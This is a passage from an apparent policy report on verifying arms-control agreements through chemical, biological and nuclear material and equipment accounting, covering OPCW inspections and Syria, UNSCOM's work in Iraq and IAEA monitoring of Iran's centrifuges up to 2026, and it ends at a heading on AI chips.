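A state could instead ask to convert a plant to peaceful work. It still had to destroy the specialised equipment but could keep the standard equipment. The converted plant may not make, process or consume any Schedule 1 or 2 chemical, and inspectors may enter it at any time for the first ten years. After that, the OPCW's Executive Council decides how much checking should continue.

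Fourteen states declared 97 chemical weapons plants, and by the end of 2023 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23 (OPCW, 2025). By July 2023 the OPCW had also verified the destruction of all declared stocks of the most dangerous class of chemical weapons, about 70,500 tonnes. Unlike destroyed agent, a working factory needs further visits, and inspectors still visited two converted plants in Libya in 2024.

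### Inspecting general-purpose plants

Many factories that were never part of a weapons programme could make a chemical warfare agent. They have the reaction vessels, pumps and chemists, and some already work with the phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine found in nerve agents and mustard gas. The Convention requires a country to declare plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals above the amounts in the table, and it opens the larger ones to inspection. It does not limit how many such plants a country may have.

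General-purpose plants now account for most of the OPCW's industry inspections. Of the 200 inspections in 2024, 137 were at these plants, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites.

Counting the chemicals in such a plant would achieve little, because it may hold no scheduled chemicals whether its owner is making paint ingredients or preparing to make a nerve agent. Inspectors instead aim in particular to verify that the plant has no Schedule 1 chemicals and, above all, is not producing any. They can compare the equipment and current work with the site's declared activities, and may take samples to test for scheduled chemicals.

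Inspectors' findings apply mainly to the time of the visit. Because reaction vessels are reusable, a plant could pass an inspection in March and make something else in April. Inspectors must give five days' notice and normally stay no more than 24 hours. They see records only if they and the host country agree that the records would help, and the country may restrict access to protect commercial secrets.

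Inspections are also rare. Each year, a country has to accept at most three inspections plus a number equal to 5% of its declared Schedule 3 and general-purpose sites, up to a maximum of 20. In a country with 100 sites, the limit is eight inspections, so the average site would be inspected at most once every 12.5 years. In a country with 1,000 sites, it would be at most once every 50 years. Inspections this infrequent may deter an owner who cannot predict when inspectors will come, but they cannot show what each plant did between visits. A government that suspects a particular site can request a challenge inspection, which does not count toward these limits, but no government requested one in 2024.

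### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a nerve agent attack killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors, along with 27 production facilities. Ships carried the declared chemicals abroad in 2014. According to the OPCW's monthly report for May, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), all the chemicals removed that year and all 27 facilities have been destroyed.

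Syria had finished destroying the chemical weapons it declared, but from 2014 onwards inspectors raised 26 issues with the declaration. By May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved what the OPCW called large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

In 2020 the Executive Council gave Bashar al-Assad's government 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, and to declare everything it still held, including sarin and any chlorine it did not need for peaceful purposes. The government did none of this, and in 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. The ban also covers chemicals that the convention's accounting leaves out, such as chlorine. Using chlorine as a weapon is illegal, but it is on none of the three schedules. A plant that makes it does not count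 as a producer of organic chemicals either, because chlorine contains no carbon.

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors search more widely. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others. Since March 2025 its teams have visited over 20 of them, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. In January 2026 the authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents, which the OPCW (2026) put at more than 50,000 pages. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

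In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in northern and central Syria. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a UN News report, notes that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. These weapons had been missing from the account for more than twelve years, although inspectors had correctly verified the destruction of everything in it. As in Iraq, inspectors could use the accounts to check only the declared part of the programme.

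Inspectors could also lose track of items that had already been found. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after Syria had reported the site to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Fighting and threats in the region forced inspectors to leave Syria in March 2026 and suspend their work for several weeks.

The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, citing a significant change in circumstances, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November the OPCW's director-general praised the country's cooperation, according to Ibrahim's (2026) article for the state news agency SANA, *OPCW commends Syria's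 cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

Inspectors can count the bombs they find, but they cannot weigh the precursors that the old government turned into chemical agent and then used in attacks. They have to estimate that quantity from documents, samples and the memories of the people who ran the plants.

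## Iraq's growth media and tagged machines, 1991 to 2003

In Iraq, inspectors accounted for a consumable material and reusable equipment at the same time. After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure that it did, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's undeclared nuclear work. In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.

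Two further resolutions covered Iraq's lawful industry. Resolution 715, of October 1991, approved a plan for monitoring dual-use sites and equipment throughout the country. Iraq refused to accept it for two years, according to an UNSCOM report that the UN published as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). Resolution 1051, of March 1996, required both Iraq and the exporting government to notify the inspectors of any sale of a listed item. Inspectors could remove or destroy any unreported import that Iraq could not explain.

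UNSCOM (1996) described its method as drawing up a material balance for each category of weapon. Inspectors kept each lawful dual-use item on their lists until Iraq had consumed or disposed of it, or until it no longer worked.

### Seventeen missing tonnes

Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals need small amounts of it to diagnose infections, while a biological weapons programme needs a great deal. In its *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995), UNSCOM compared Iraq's imports with its hospitals' needs. A state purchasing body had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the shipment would have lasted them almost 200 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

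The packaging was also inconsistent with Iraq's explanation. Medium spoils soon after opening, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, but these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, although UNSCOM had learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of growth medium in storage, which left 17 missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and the paperwork after the Gulf War. By this account, no medium had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq also hadn't tried to resupply the hospitals that lost theirs, though it still had plenty. It presented delivery documents and later admitted it had "recreated" them.

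The gap was more than 40% of the shipment and equal to at least 85 years of hospital use, so UNSCOM, unlike inspectors at a uranium plant, could detect it without precise measurements. Lawful demand was so small that no plausible correction to the hospital figures could have explained the gap. A chemical company that lawfully consumes thousands of tonnes of a precursor would be much harder to catch this way.

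### The admissions of 1995

UNSCOM had first tried to draw up a balance of growth medium and equipment in autumn 1994. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the later war, this work strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that the Al Hakam plant made biological weapon agents. Iraq said the plant was for animal feed. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used the unexplained purchases to make such agents. In June it repeated the warning in its *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), citing new documents from supplier countries.

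On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and produced agents, but denied putting any into weapons. It made the admission partly because the missing growth medium had made its denial of the programme hard to sustain. A later account by the United Nations (2003) lists suppliers' information about growth medium and equipment among the evidence that Iraq had to answer that May and June. Sanctions probably also had much to do with the timing, since Iraq wanted the Council to lift them. In late June its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered to settle the biological question if UNSCOM first declared the chemical and missile files closed.

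Iraq's next admission came after General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had been in charge of its weapons programmes for long periods, defected to Jordan in early August. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted two weeks earlier and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, as UNSCOM recorded in its October *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). Inspectors could estimate from the growth medium roughly how much agent Iraq could have made, but not what Iraq had done with it.

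### Why the balance never closed

Once Iraq had admitted making biological agents, it could record missing growth medium as consumed in that work. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had manipulated its production and consumption figures to hide the gap. This would be the same kind of false consumption entry as in the thiodiglycol example, but on a national scale.

The inspectors could not check the new figures. Iraq had few records of how much agent it had made, so it estimated the amount and then calculated how much medium that would have taken, which meant that neither figure could be used to check the other. Iraq also claimed that it had lost medium while evacuating Al Hakam, though nobody could establish how much, and that thieves had taken more, which UNSCOM thought was probably untrue.

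UNSCOM had trouble counting even the growth medium it destroyed in 1996, because Iraq had already opened most of the containers and some were mislabeled. For one type of medium, the inspectors estimated that they had destroyed between 200 and 470 kg, while Iraq's declaration implied 625 kg. UNSCOM considered the import figures the only firm part of the material balance, but suspected that it did not know of every purchase. When international experts reviewed the account in July 1998, they could not verify any part of it.

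UNSCOM could still estimate the minimum amount unaccounted for. It took the imports it knew about and subtracted what it had destroyed and what Iraq claimed to have used or lost, except for the claimed theft, which it did not believe. For four important types of medium, at least 2,160 kg remained unexplained. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 17 tonnes, because UNSCOM had since learned of other imports and Iraq had declared uses it previously denied.

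The unexplained amount could have had several causes:

gap = hidden stock + undeclared use + unrecorded losses + errors in the figures

Inspectors could estimate how much growth medium was unaccounted for, but not how much of it Iraq had used and how much it had hidden. A tonne secretly used in 1990 would have left the same gap in the 1998 accounts as a tonne hidden in a warehouse. Either would have made Iraq's declaration false, but only the hidden tonne could still have gone into new weapons.

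In 2002 the British and US governments cited the missing growth medium in their case against Iraq. That October the CIA stated in *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. US analysts had other reasons for believing this, including reports of mobile laboratories, so the missing growth medium does not fully explain their mistake.

After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. It concluded that Iraq's capability to make weapons of mass destruction had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". It also judged that two trailers suspected of being mobile laboratories were almost certainly built to generate hydrogen.

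A former member of the weapons programme told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had used about 550 kg of the "lost" growth medium in undeclared production before the 1991 war. If so, UNSCOM was right to reject Iraq's account, but that medium no longer existed. The Group saw only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any of the resulting agent until 2003, though it could not prove that Iraq had destroyed it all. The explanation came from one witness and covers only about a quarter of the minimum gap.

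In August 1998, Iraq argued that UNSCOM should declare it compliant unless the inspectors could show that it still had banned items. UNSCOM refused, because the Security Council had made full disclosure Iraq's responsibility and Iraq controlled the records. This was a sensible rule for judging compliance, since a government could otherwise benefit from destroying its records, but it was a poor guide to what Iraq still possessed. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, in breach of Resolution 687, and so could not prove some claims that may have been true. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, thought the inspectors' methods might never have resolved some of the remaining uncertainties.

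### Tagging the machines

The equipment account covered items such as fermenters, which are vessels used to grow microbes for vaccines and other products. Inspectors first surveyed a site to find out what it could do. They then attached a bar-coded tag, designed to show tampering, to each important machine and recorded the machine's location, source and history of use in a database. Iraq had to declare its dual-use equipment every six months, and some important sites also reported monthly on matters such as staffing, water and electricity. Inspectors based in Baghdad returned to check, usually without notice.

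By January 1999 UNSCOM had more than 300 sites in its monitoring database and had tagged 1,334 pieces of biological equipment and 833 pieces of chemical equipment. The sites included breweries, dairies, universities and hospitals, because a biological weapons programme can use small and fairly simple facilities. To monitor this one country, UNSCOM had more than 200 long-term staff, about 700 visiting specialists a year and a budget of around $35 million, not counting the aircraft and laboratory work that governments provided free.

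The tags worked well for detecting movement. Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving tagged chemical equipment, and UNSCOM occasionally refused permission because the new arrangement could have served a weapons programme with almost no modification. In June and July 1995 inspectors found that Iraq had moved and used four major items without permission. Iraq put them back after UNSCOM ordered it to.

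A tag could not show how many batches a machine had made, or whether a vessel had held a vaccine or a weapon agent. Cameras were more useful for monitoring missiles. Inspectors chose about 50 "check points", production stages that critical parts had to pass through, and by filming most of them could estimate how many missiles Iraq was building. But a camera pointed at a closed fermenter shows only that somebody is operating it, so UNSCOM treated cameras as a secondary tool at biological sites and relied mainly on visits, records and interviews.

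It also planned to install sensors to record how often and how long equipment ran, so inspectors could compare operating time with declared output. It already recorded electricity use at some sites. These measurements would have provided some of the information the tags missed, though a fermenter's running time does not show which organism is inside.

Inspectors were monitoring Al Hakam before Iraq admitted that it had been a weapons plant. By April 1995 they had 16 cameras there, and they visited more than 20 times in the next six months. The plant was by then producing a biological pesticide. Several people later told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq made the pesticide as cover for keeping the equipment and the ability to use it. Inspectors had to look beyond the plant's current work for evidence of its past. That evidence included the growth-medium balance, false purchasing documents and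 an air-filtration system that an animal-feed factory would not need. UNSCOM had the buildings and equipment destroyed in 1996.

Tags also did not help inspectors find undeclared machines. Years after monitoring began, UNSCOM's biological team was still discovering equipment and whole sites that Iraq should have declared. Before inspectors arrived in 1991, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant. It moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996, and UNSCOM oversaw their destruction in 1997.

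Iraq's claims that machines no longer existed were easier to test than its claims about growth medium, because a wrecked machine should leave scrap. When Iraq produced wreckage, inspectors could count it, as they did with the serial-numbered parts of missiles. But Iraq showed them no remains of four filling machines that it said bombing had destroyed at one site, and it had earlier declared that no equipment there had been destroyed. The equipment account still had gaps in 2003. The Washington Examiner's *What Happened to Iraq's Biological Agent Storage Tanks or the Spray Dryer* quotes the Iraq Survey Group's figures for mobile tanks, one type of dual-use equipment. Iraq had acquired at least 47 and reported destroying 24, leaving at least 23 that it had not reported destroyed.

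### Four years without inspectors

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. UNMOVIC resumed inspections on 27 November 2002, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). The interruption made little difference to the dispute over the old growth medium, which concerned imports from before the Gulf War, but it made new production harder to rule out. During the 1990s Iraq had worked on making its own medium to get round sanctions, and import records would not include any medium made in Iraq.

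The interruption broke the inspectors' continuity of knowledge about the machines, and a new count could not restore it. An inspector who returned to find a fermenter in its old place, with its tag intact, would not know how it had been used in the previous four years. *Iraq*, a report by the US Congressional Research Service, notes that many people suspected Iraq of hiding weapons work in dual-use plants during this period. It suggests that judgements of Iraq's compliance may have depended less on evidence than on assumptions about how useful inspections were.

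UNMOVIC began tagging equipment again. UN News (2003) reported in February that missile inspectors had tagged equipment that UNSCOM had previously destroyed, which suggests that Iraq had repaired or rebuilt it. Inspectors therefore could not assume that a machine recorded as destroyed would stay out of use.

Hans Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in March that his teams had so far found no underground chemical or biological facilities. In the statement, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, he said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. The invasion began later that month, less than four months after inspections resumed.

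According to the Iraq Inquiry, the Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq could have restarted a basic biological weapons programme within a few weeks to a few months, but found no indication that it was doing so. Even from a complete list of Iraq's fermenters, inspectors would have learned much more about whether Iraq could restart the programme than about whether it had.

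## Iran's centrifuges and the limits on reusable machines

UNSCOM's tags recorded where Iraq's fermenters stood but did not limit what the machines could make. The July 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was meant to limit production by capping both the number of centrifuges Iran could use to enrich uranium and the amount of enriched uranium it could keep. It is the closest precedent for an agreed limit on reusable production equipment. The deal took effect in January 2016, and the IAEA could verify it on the agreed terms for a little over three years before Iran began to withdraw from it step by step.

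### Separative work

A centrifuge spins a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride gas. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so an enrichment plant links many into groups called cascades.

Separative work is the measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium, and so of what centrifuges can do in a given time:

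separative work = machines × yearly output per machine × years

A centrifuge's yearly output depends on its design. Iran's oldest type, the IR-1, does much less separative work than later types such as the IR-6, so a count of machines is of little use unless it also records their types. The total separative work rises every day the machines run, just as a stock of chips can perform more computation the longer it runs.

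The work needed to make a weapon depends heavily on how enriched the starting uranium is. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. At 4% enrichment, the level of reactor fuel, it is one in 25, and at 60% it is three in five. To get from natural uranium to 4%, a plant must remove about 115 of the 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. To get from 4% to 60%, it must remove only about 23 more. Counting atoms is cruder than calculating separative work and ignores the uranium-235 that a plant loses in its waste, but it shows why a stock of low-enriched uranium saves a weapon-maker most of the effort.

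### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon, counting from the day it decided to break its commitments. It leaves out the time needed to build the weapon itself. In its simplest form:

breakout time = separative work still needed / (machines × yearly output per machine)

Suppose each machine does one unit of separative work a year, and making enough material for a weapon from natural uranium takes 5,000 units. The state may also have a stock of low-enriched uranium, large enough for a weapon, on which its machines have already done two-thirds of that work. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

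| Machines | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from the low-enriched stock |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 20,000 | 3 months | 1 month |

If a deal limited only the number of centrifuges, a country with 5,000 could cut its breakout time from a year to four months by running them lawfully and stockpiling the enriched uranium. If it limited only the stockpile, a country with 20,000 centrifuges could start from natural uranium and break out in three months.

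In April 2015, when the negotiators announced the outline of the deal, the US government published its own estimate of Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. It estimated two to three months, and said the deal would extend this to at least a year for at least ten years. The estimate for the deal assumed that Iran would be within the limits on both machines and uranium when it broke out. A secret plant would have shortened the time. In February 2023, after Iran had abandoned both limits, the senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl told Congress that breakout time had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days.

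### The limits of 2015

*Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the deal's nuclear commitments. Iran could operate no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all IR-1s, in no more than 30 cascades at its main plant at Natanz. It could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Different parts of the deal were to last for different periods.

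| Commitment | Duration from January 2016 |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1s enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Stock of no more than 300 kg, enriched to at most 3.67% | 15 years |
| Continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges | 15 years |
| Inventory and surveillance of key centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

The 300 kg limit was stricter than it looks because uranium hexafluoride is about a third fluorine by weight. The permitted stock contained about 203 kg of uranium, of which at most 7.4 kg was uranium-235. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the entire permitted stock held less than a third of what Iran needed. Iran would have had to produce the rest from natural uranium, which takes the most separative work.

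Iran had to dilute any enriched uranium above 300 kg to the natural level or sell it abroad in return for natural uranium. The deal set no ceiling on natural uranium hexafluoride, as Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* points out, so the limit on centrifuges was the only restraint on that material. Russian-made reactor fuel did not count towards the 300 kg cap, and fuel made in Iran could be exempt if a technical group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into hexafluoride. That test is similar to the IAEA's rule for ending safeguards on irrecoverable material, but the exempt fuel stayed under safeguards.

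Iran could also keep up to 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, its underground plant, but for 15 years it could have no nuclear material there. Some of those machines were to produce stable isotopes of other elements, and the others were to stand idle. The machines at Fordow were counted, but they could not lawfully add to the stock of enriched uranium.

### Spares, repairs and new machines

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, records that Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, and eliminated 98% of its enriched uranium. The centrifuge figure is consistent with the deal's limits, which allowed 5,060 machines at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow, a total of 6,104, or a little under a third of about 19,000. Iran had to export or dilute the surplus uranium, but it still owned the surplus centrifuges, which were stored in working order in a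 hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring.

Negotiators kept the stored centrifuges because centrifuges break, and a plant that could not replace them would slowly shut down. Iran could take an IR-1 from storage only to replace a failed or damaged IR-1, one for one, and the IAEA had to confirm the failure before anyone removed the old machine. Without that check, Iran could have reported a working centrifuge as broken, taken a replacement and kept both.

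Iran could not build more IR-1s until its spares fell to 500. It could then build no more each month than had failed in an average month, and could not let its spares rise above 500. These rules kept the number of operating machines constant for ten years. Wear therefore did not reduce the separative work Iran could do, and only the limit on stored uranium stopped that work from accumulating.

Replacing an IR-1 with a newer, better machine would raise output without changing the count, so the deal also specified which types Iran could test and how many of each. Iran had to agree with the other parties on how to describe each type, and on a procedure for measuring the performance of three of them. When it tested advanced machines in cascades, it had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium back together, so that the research left it with no enriched uranium. From the end of the eighth year,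 it could make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors, the parts that spin, until the end of the tenth year.

An inspector who counted only finished centrifuges would miss any that Iran assembled somewhere else. The deal therefore also covered two essential components, rotor tubes and the flexible joints called bellows. The number of rotors limited how many centrifuges could exist. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all these parts, including those inside existing centrifuges, and report each change. Inspectors could count and number each one. Iran also had to declare the equipment it used to make the parts, wherever it was, and let the IAEA monitor it continuously.

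### How the machines and the uranium checked each other

Suppose a plant has 5,000 machines that each do one unit of work a year, and a kilogram of low-enriched uranium takes five units. The plant should make about 1,000 kg a year. If inspectors weigh 1,300 kg, the plant has more machines, or more powerful ones, than the owner declared. If inspectors weigh only 700 kg, the machines may have stood idle, or somebody may have removed some of the product. Either discrepancy needs explaining, and inspectors can detect it only by comparing the number of machines with the weight of the uranium.

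The deal's cap on enriched uranium dealt with the rising ceiling described in the first section. A plant making 1,000 kg of enriched uranium a year would produce the permitted 203 kg in under eleven weeks. It could keep running, but Iran would have to dilute or export any further output. The machines' past work always ended up in a material that inspectors could weigh, and the cap kept that material from building up.

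Weighing the product would not expose a secret plant, since inspectors would never see what it made. But to run such a plant, Iran would have had to get both centrifuges and uranium past the inspectors, and the deal tracked both from an early stage. The rotor inventory covered the centrifuges, and the IAEA could monitor all ore concentrate, which uranium mills produce, until it reached a declared conversion plant.

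If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, Iran and the other parties had up to 24 days to settle access: 14 for Iran and the agency to agree, seven for a joint commission to advise, and three for Iran to act on the advice. That delay matters more for machines than for uranium. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find on surfaces afterwards, but a workshop that makes rotors does not need to handle uranium, so its owner could empty it without leaving that kind of trace.

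The monitoring was cheap by the standards of arms control. The IAEA puts the cost of verifying the deal and the Additional Protocol in Iran at €10.4 million a year, in 2025 prices. The deal ended for political reasons, not because the accounting failed. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits in stages. The deal's good record therefore covers a short period, during which Iran was mostly willing to comply. Even if the deal had survived, the cap of 5,060 centrifuges would have lapsed in January 2026.

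### How inspectors lost count of the machines

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped implementing the deal altogether and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It agreed to leave the IAEA's extra cameras and instruments running, but kept the recordings in Iran under seal. Inspectors were to watch the footage and fill in the gap if the deal was revived.

The plan had partly failed by June 2021, when an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data, according to the agency's June 2022 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Iran did not let inspectors install replacement cameras until December 2021, and they could not rule out that someone had made parts there in the meantime. The agency concluded that it could no longer recover a full record of rotor and bellows production. It could still check whether Iran's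 eventual declarations were consistent with the surviving footage.

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the agency to remove the monitoring equipment that went beyond Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement. Over the next three days inspectors took down 27 cameras and the instruments that measured enrichment at Natanz and the flow of heavy water at another plant. About 40 cameras required by the safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The agency could therefore still monitor declared uranium, but not the workshops where Iran made centrifuges.

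The IAEA said it might still be able to reconstruct events if the cameras were back within three or four weeks. According to The Iran Primer's *Part 3*, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that Iran could now make centrifuges and send them to unknown locations. By September, more than twelve weeks had passed without the cameras, and the agency's next quarterly report, also titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), listed what it would take to recover. Iran would have to hand over all its records, inspectors would need additional powers, and the sealed footage would have to prove complete and accurate. Even then, the agency expected considerable difficulty confirming Iran's centrifuge inventory.

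The surveillance of stored centrifuges had ended too, so inspectors could no longer tell how many spares Iran was taking out or whether each one replaced a broken machine. The storage arrangement had depended on continuous monitoring, and without it Iran simply had a large reserve of centrifuges.

The IAEA's September report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), states that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and will not be able to restore it. The agency had earlier described the loss as a difficulty.

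### Why a new inspection cannot restore the count

During these years inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly, and could count the centrifuges installed there. Shortly before the war of June 2025 there were more than 20,000, in 125 cascades. Inspectors did not know how many others existed. In principle they could calculate that number as they would for uranium:

machines elsewhere = opening stock + machines built − machines scrapped − machines found

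Suppose the last reliable count was 19,000 centrifuges. Iran declares that it has since built 8,000 and scrapped 3,000, and inspectors find the expected 24,000. If Iran had really built 10,000 and hidden 2,000, inspectors would still find 24,000 and the declared figures would still balance. Recounting the visible machines would not reveal the error, because it is in the number built, which only the cameras in the workshops could have checked independently.

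The owner of a declared enrichment plant has less freedom to invent figures for uranium than for centrifuges. Uranium-235 is conserved, so a false entry in one place creates a discrepancy in another. Building a new centrifuge does not change the number already on the list, so inspectors who count 24,000 machines cannot work out whether there should have been 26,000.

Durability cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the IAEA's list of permanent losses also includes uranium ore concentrate and heavy water, which are materials. The agency had also depended on the 2015 deal to monitor their production. Once Iran could make any of these things unobserved, inspectors had no independent total to compare with its stocks. They did have one for enriched uranium, because they kept working in the enrichment plants under the ordinary safeguards agreement until June 2025.

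Iran may not have a large secret stock of centrifuges, since it was openly installing thousands of advanced machines in these years and may have had few to spare. The sealed footage, if it survives, could also narrow the range for the period before June 2022. But inspectors would still have to judge how plausible Iran's account was, because they could no longer check it against a complete record.

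### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA it intended to open a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the time the attacks ended on 24 June, they had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) estimates that the strikes destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 installed centrifuges.

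The IAEA also concluded from satellite images that the attacks had hit centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan. The attacks reduced Iran's stock of centrifuges and made it harder to build new ones, but inspectors still did not know how many Iran had made and stored elsewhere since 2021.

On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded site. His reply covered only material because the safeguards agreement accounts for material. The 2015 deal had required Iran to report the whereabouts of centrifuges and their parts, but Iran had stopped applying it.

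The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on steps for resuming inspections, and in the following months inspectors returned to sites the bombing had missed. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking the agency to report on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged site except an early-stage construction project, but had not entered any of the damaged ones, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

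### What inspectors know after the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) reports damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant. The attacks affected nuclear sites much less than those in 2025, but inspections stopped again. When they resumed in June, inspectors could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power station. The agency could not verify Iran's uranium stock or centrifuge inventory. It knew much more about how much uranium Iran had before the bombing than about how many centrifuges it had.

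| | Enriched uranium | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Last known amount | 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Over 20,000 installed before the June 2025 strikes |
| Last check on total holdings | May to June 2025 | February 2021 |
| Condition since the strikes | Unverified; much of it probably intact | Most installed machines destroyed or disabled; others unknown |
| IAEA's view of the lost record in 2025 | In urgent need of attention | Impossible to restore |

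The uranium figure is a close estimate. It includes 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this and calculated the other 8 kg from plant records. At 60%, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* likewise reports that, by the IAEA's measure, this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In March Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount of this material was in tunnels at Isfahan.

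If inspectors get in, they can weigh the remaining uranium and compare it with the 440.9 kg stock. The result may still be inconclusive, because Iran could say that the bombing buried or scattered some of the uranium, much as Iraq blamed rioters for its missing growth medium. A significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium at 60%, less than a tenth of the stock, so even a modest unexplained loss would be serious. Inspectors would at least know how much uranium was unaccounted for, which they cannot work out for the centrifuges because they have no reliable starting count.

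The lack of a centrifuge count matters more now than it would have in 2016. Iran's uranium was enriched so little then that a breakout would have required thousands of machines, which are hard to hide. Uranium at 60% needs far less further enrichment, so a small undeclared plant could be enough. The material account can still put a rough upper limit on how many weapons Iran could make from its known 60% stock, but without a count of the machines, nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how quickly it could make them.

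In November the IAEA told its members that it did not know the exact location of Iran's fourth enrichment plant or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, which would put it close to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The agency has never inspected the plant, so it has never counted any centrifuges there.

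At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran replied that information from inspections would reach Washington, and that nobody could guarantee it would not help in choosing targets for new attacks. At the end of the month, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of the sites as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV.

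Iran's security concerns reflect a real difficulty in accounting for any equipment. To show that none of its machines is missing, a state must disclose where they all are, and an adversary that obtained the list could use it to destroy them. However, Iran also has an obvious interest in concealment, and its safeguards agreement does not let it make inspections conditional on its security concerns.

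## How AI chips compare with uranium and chemical precursors

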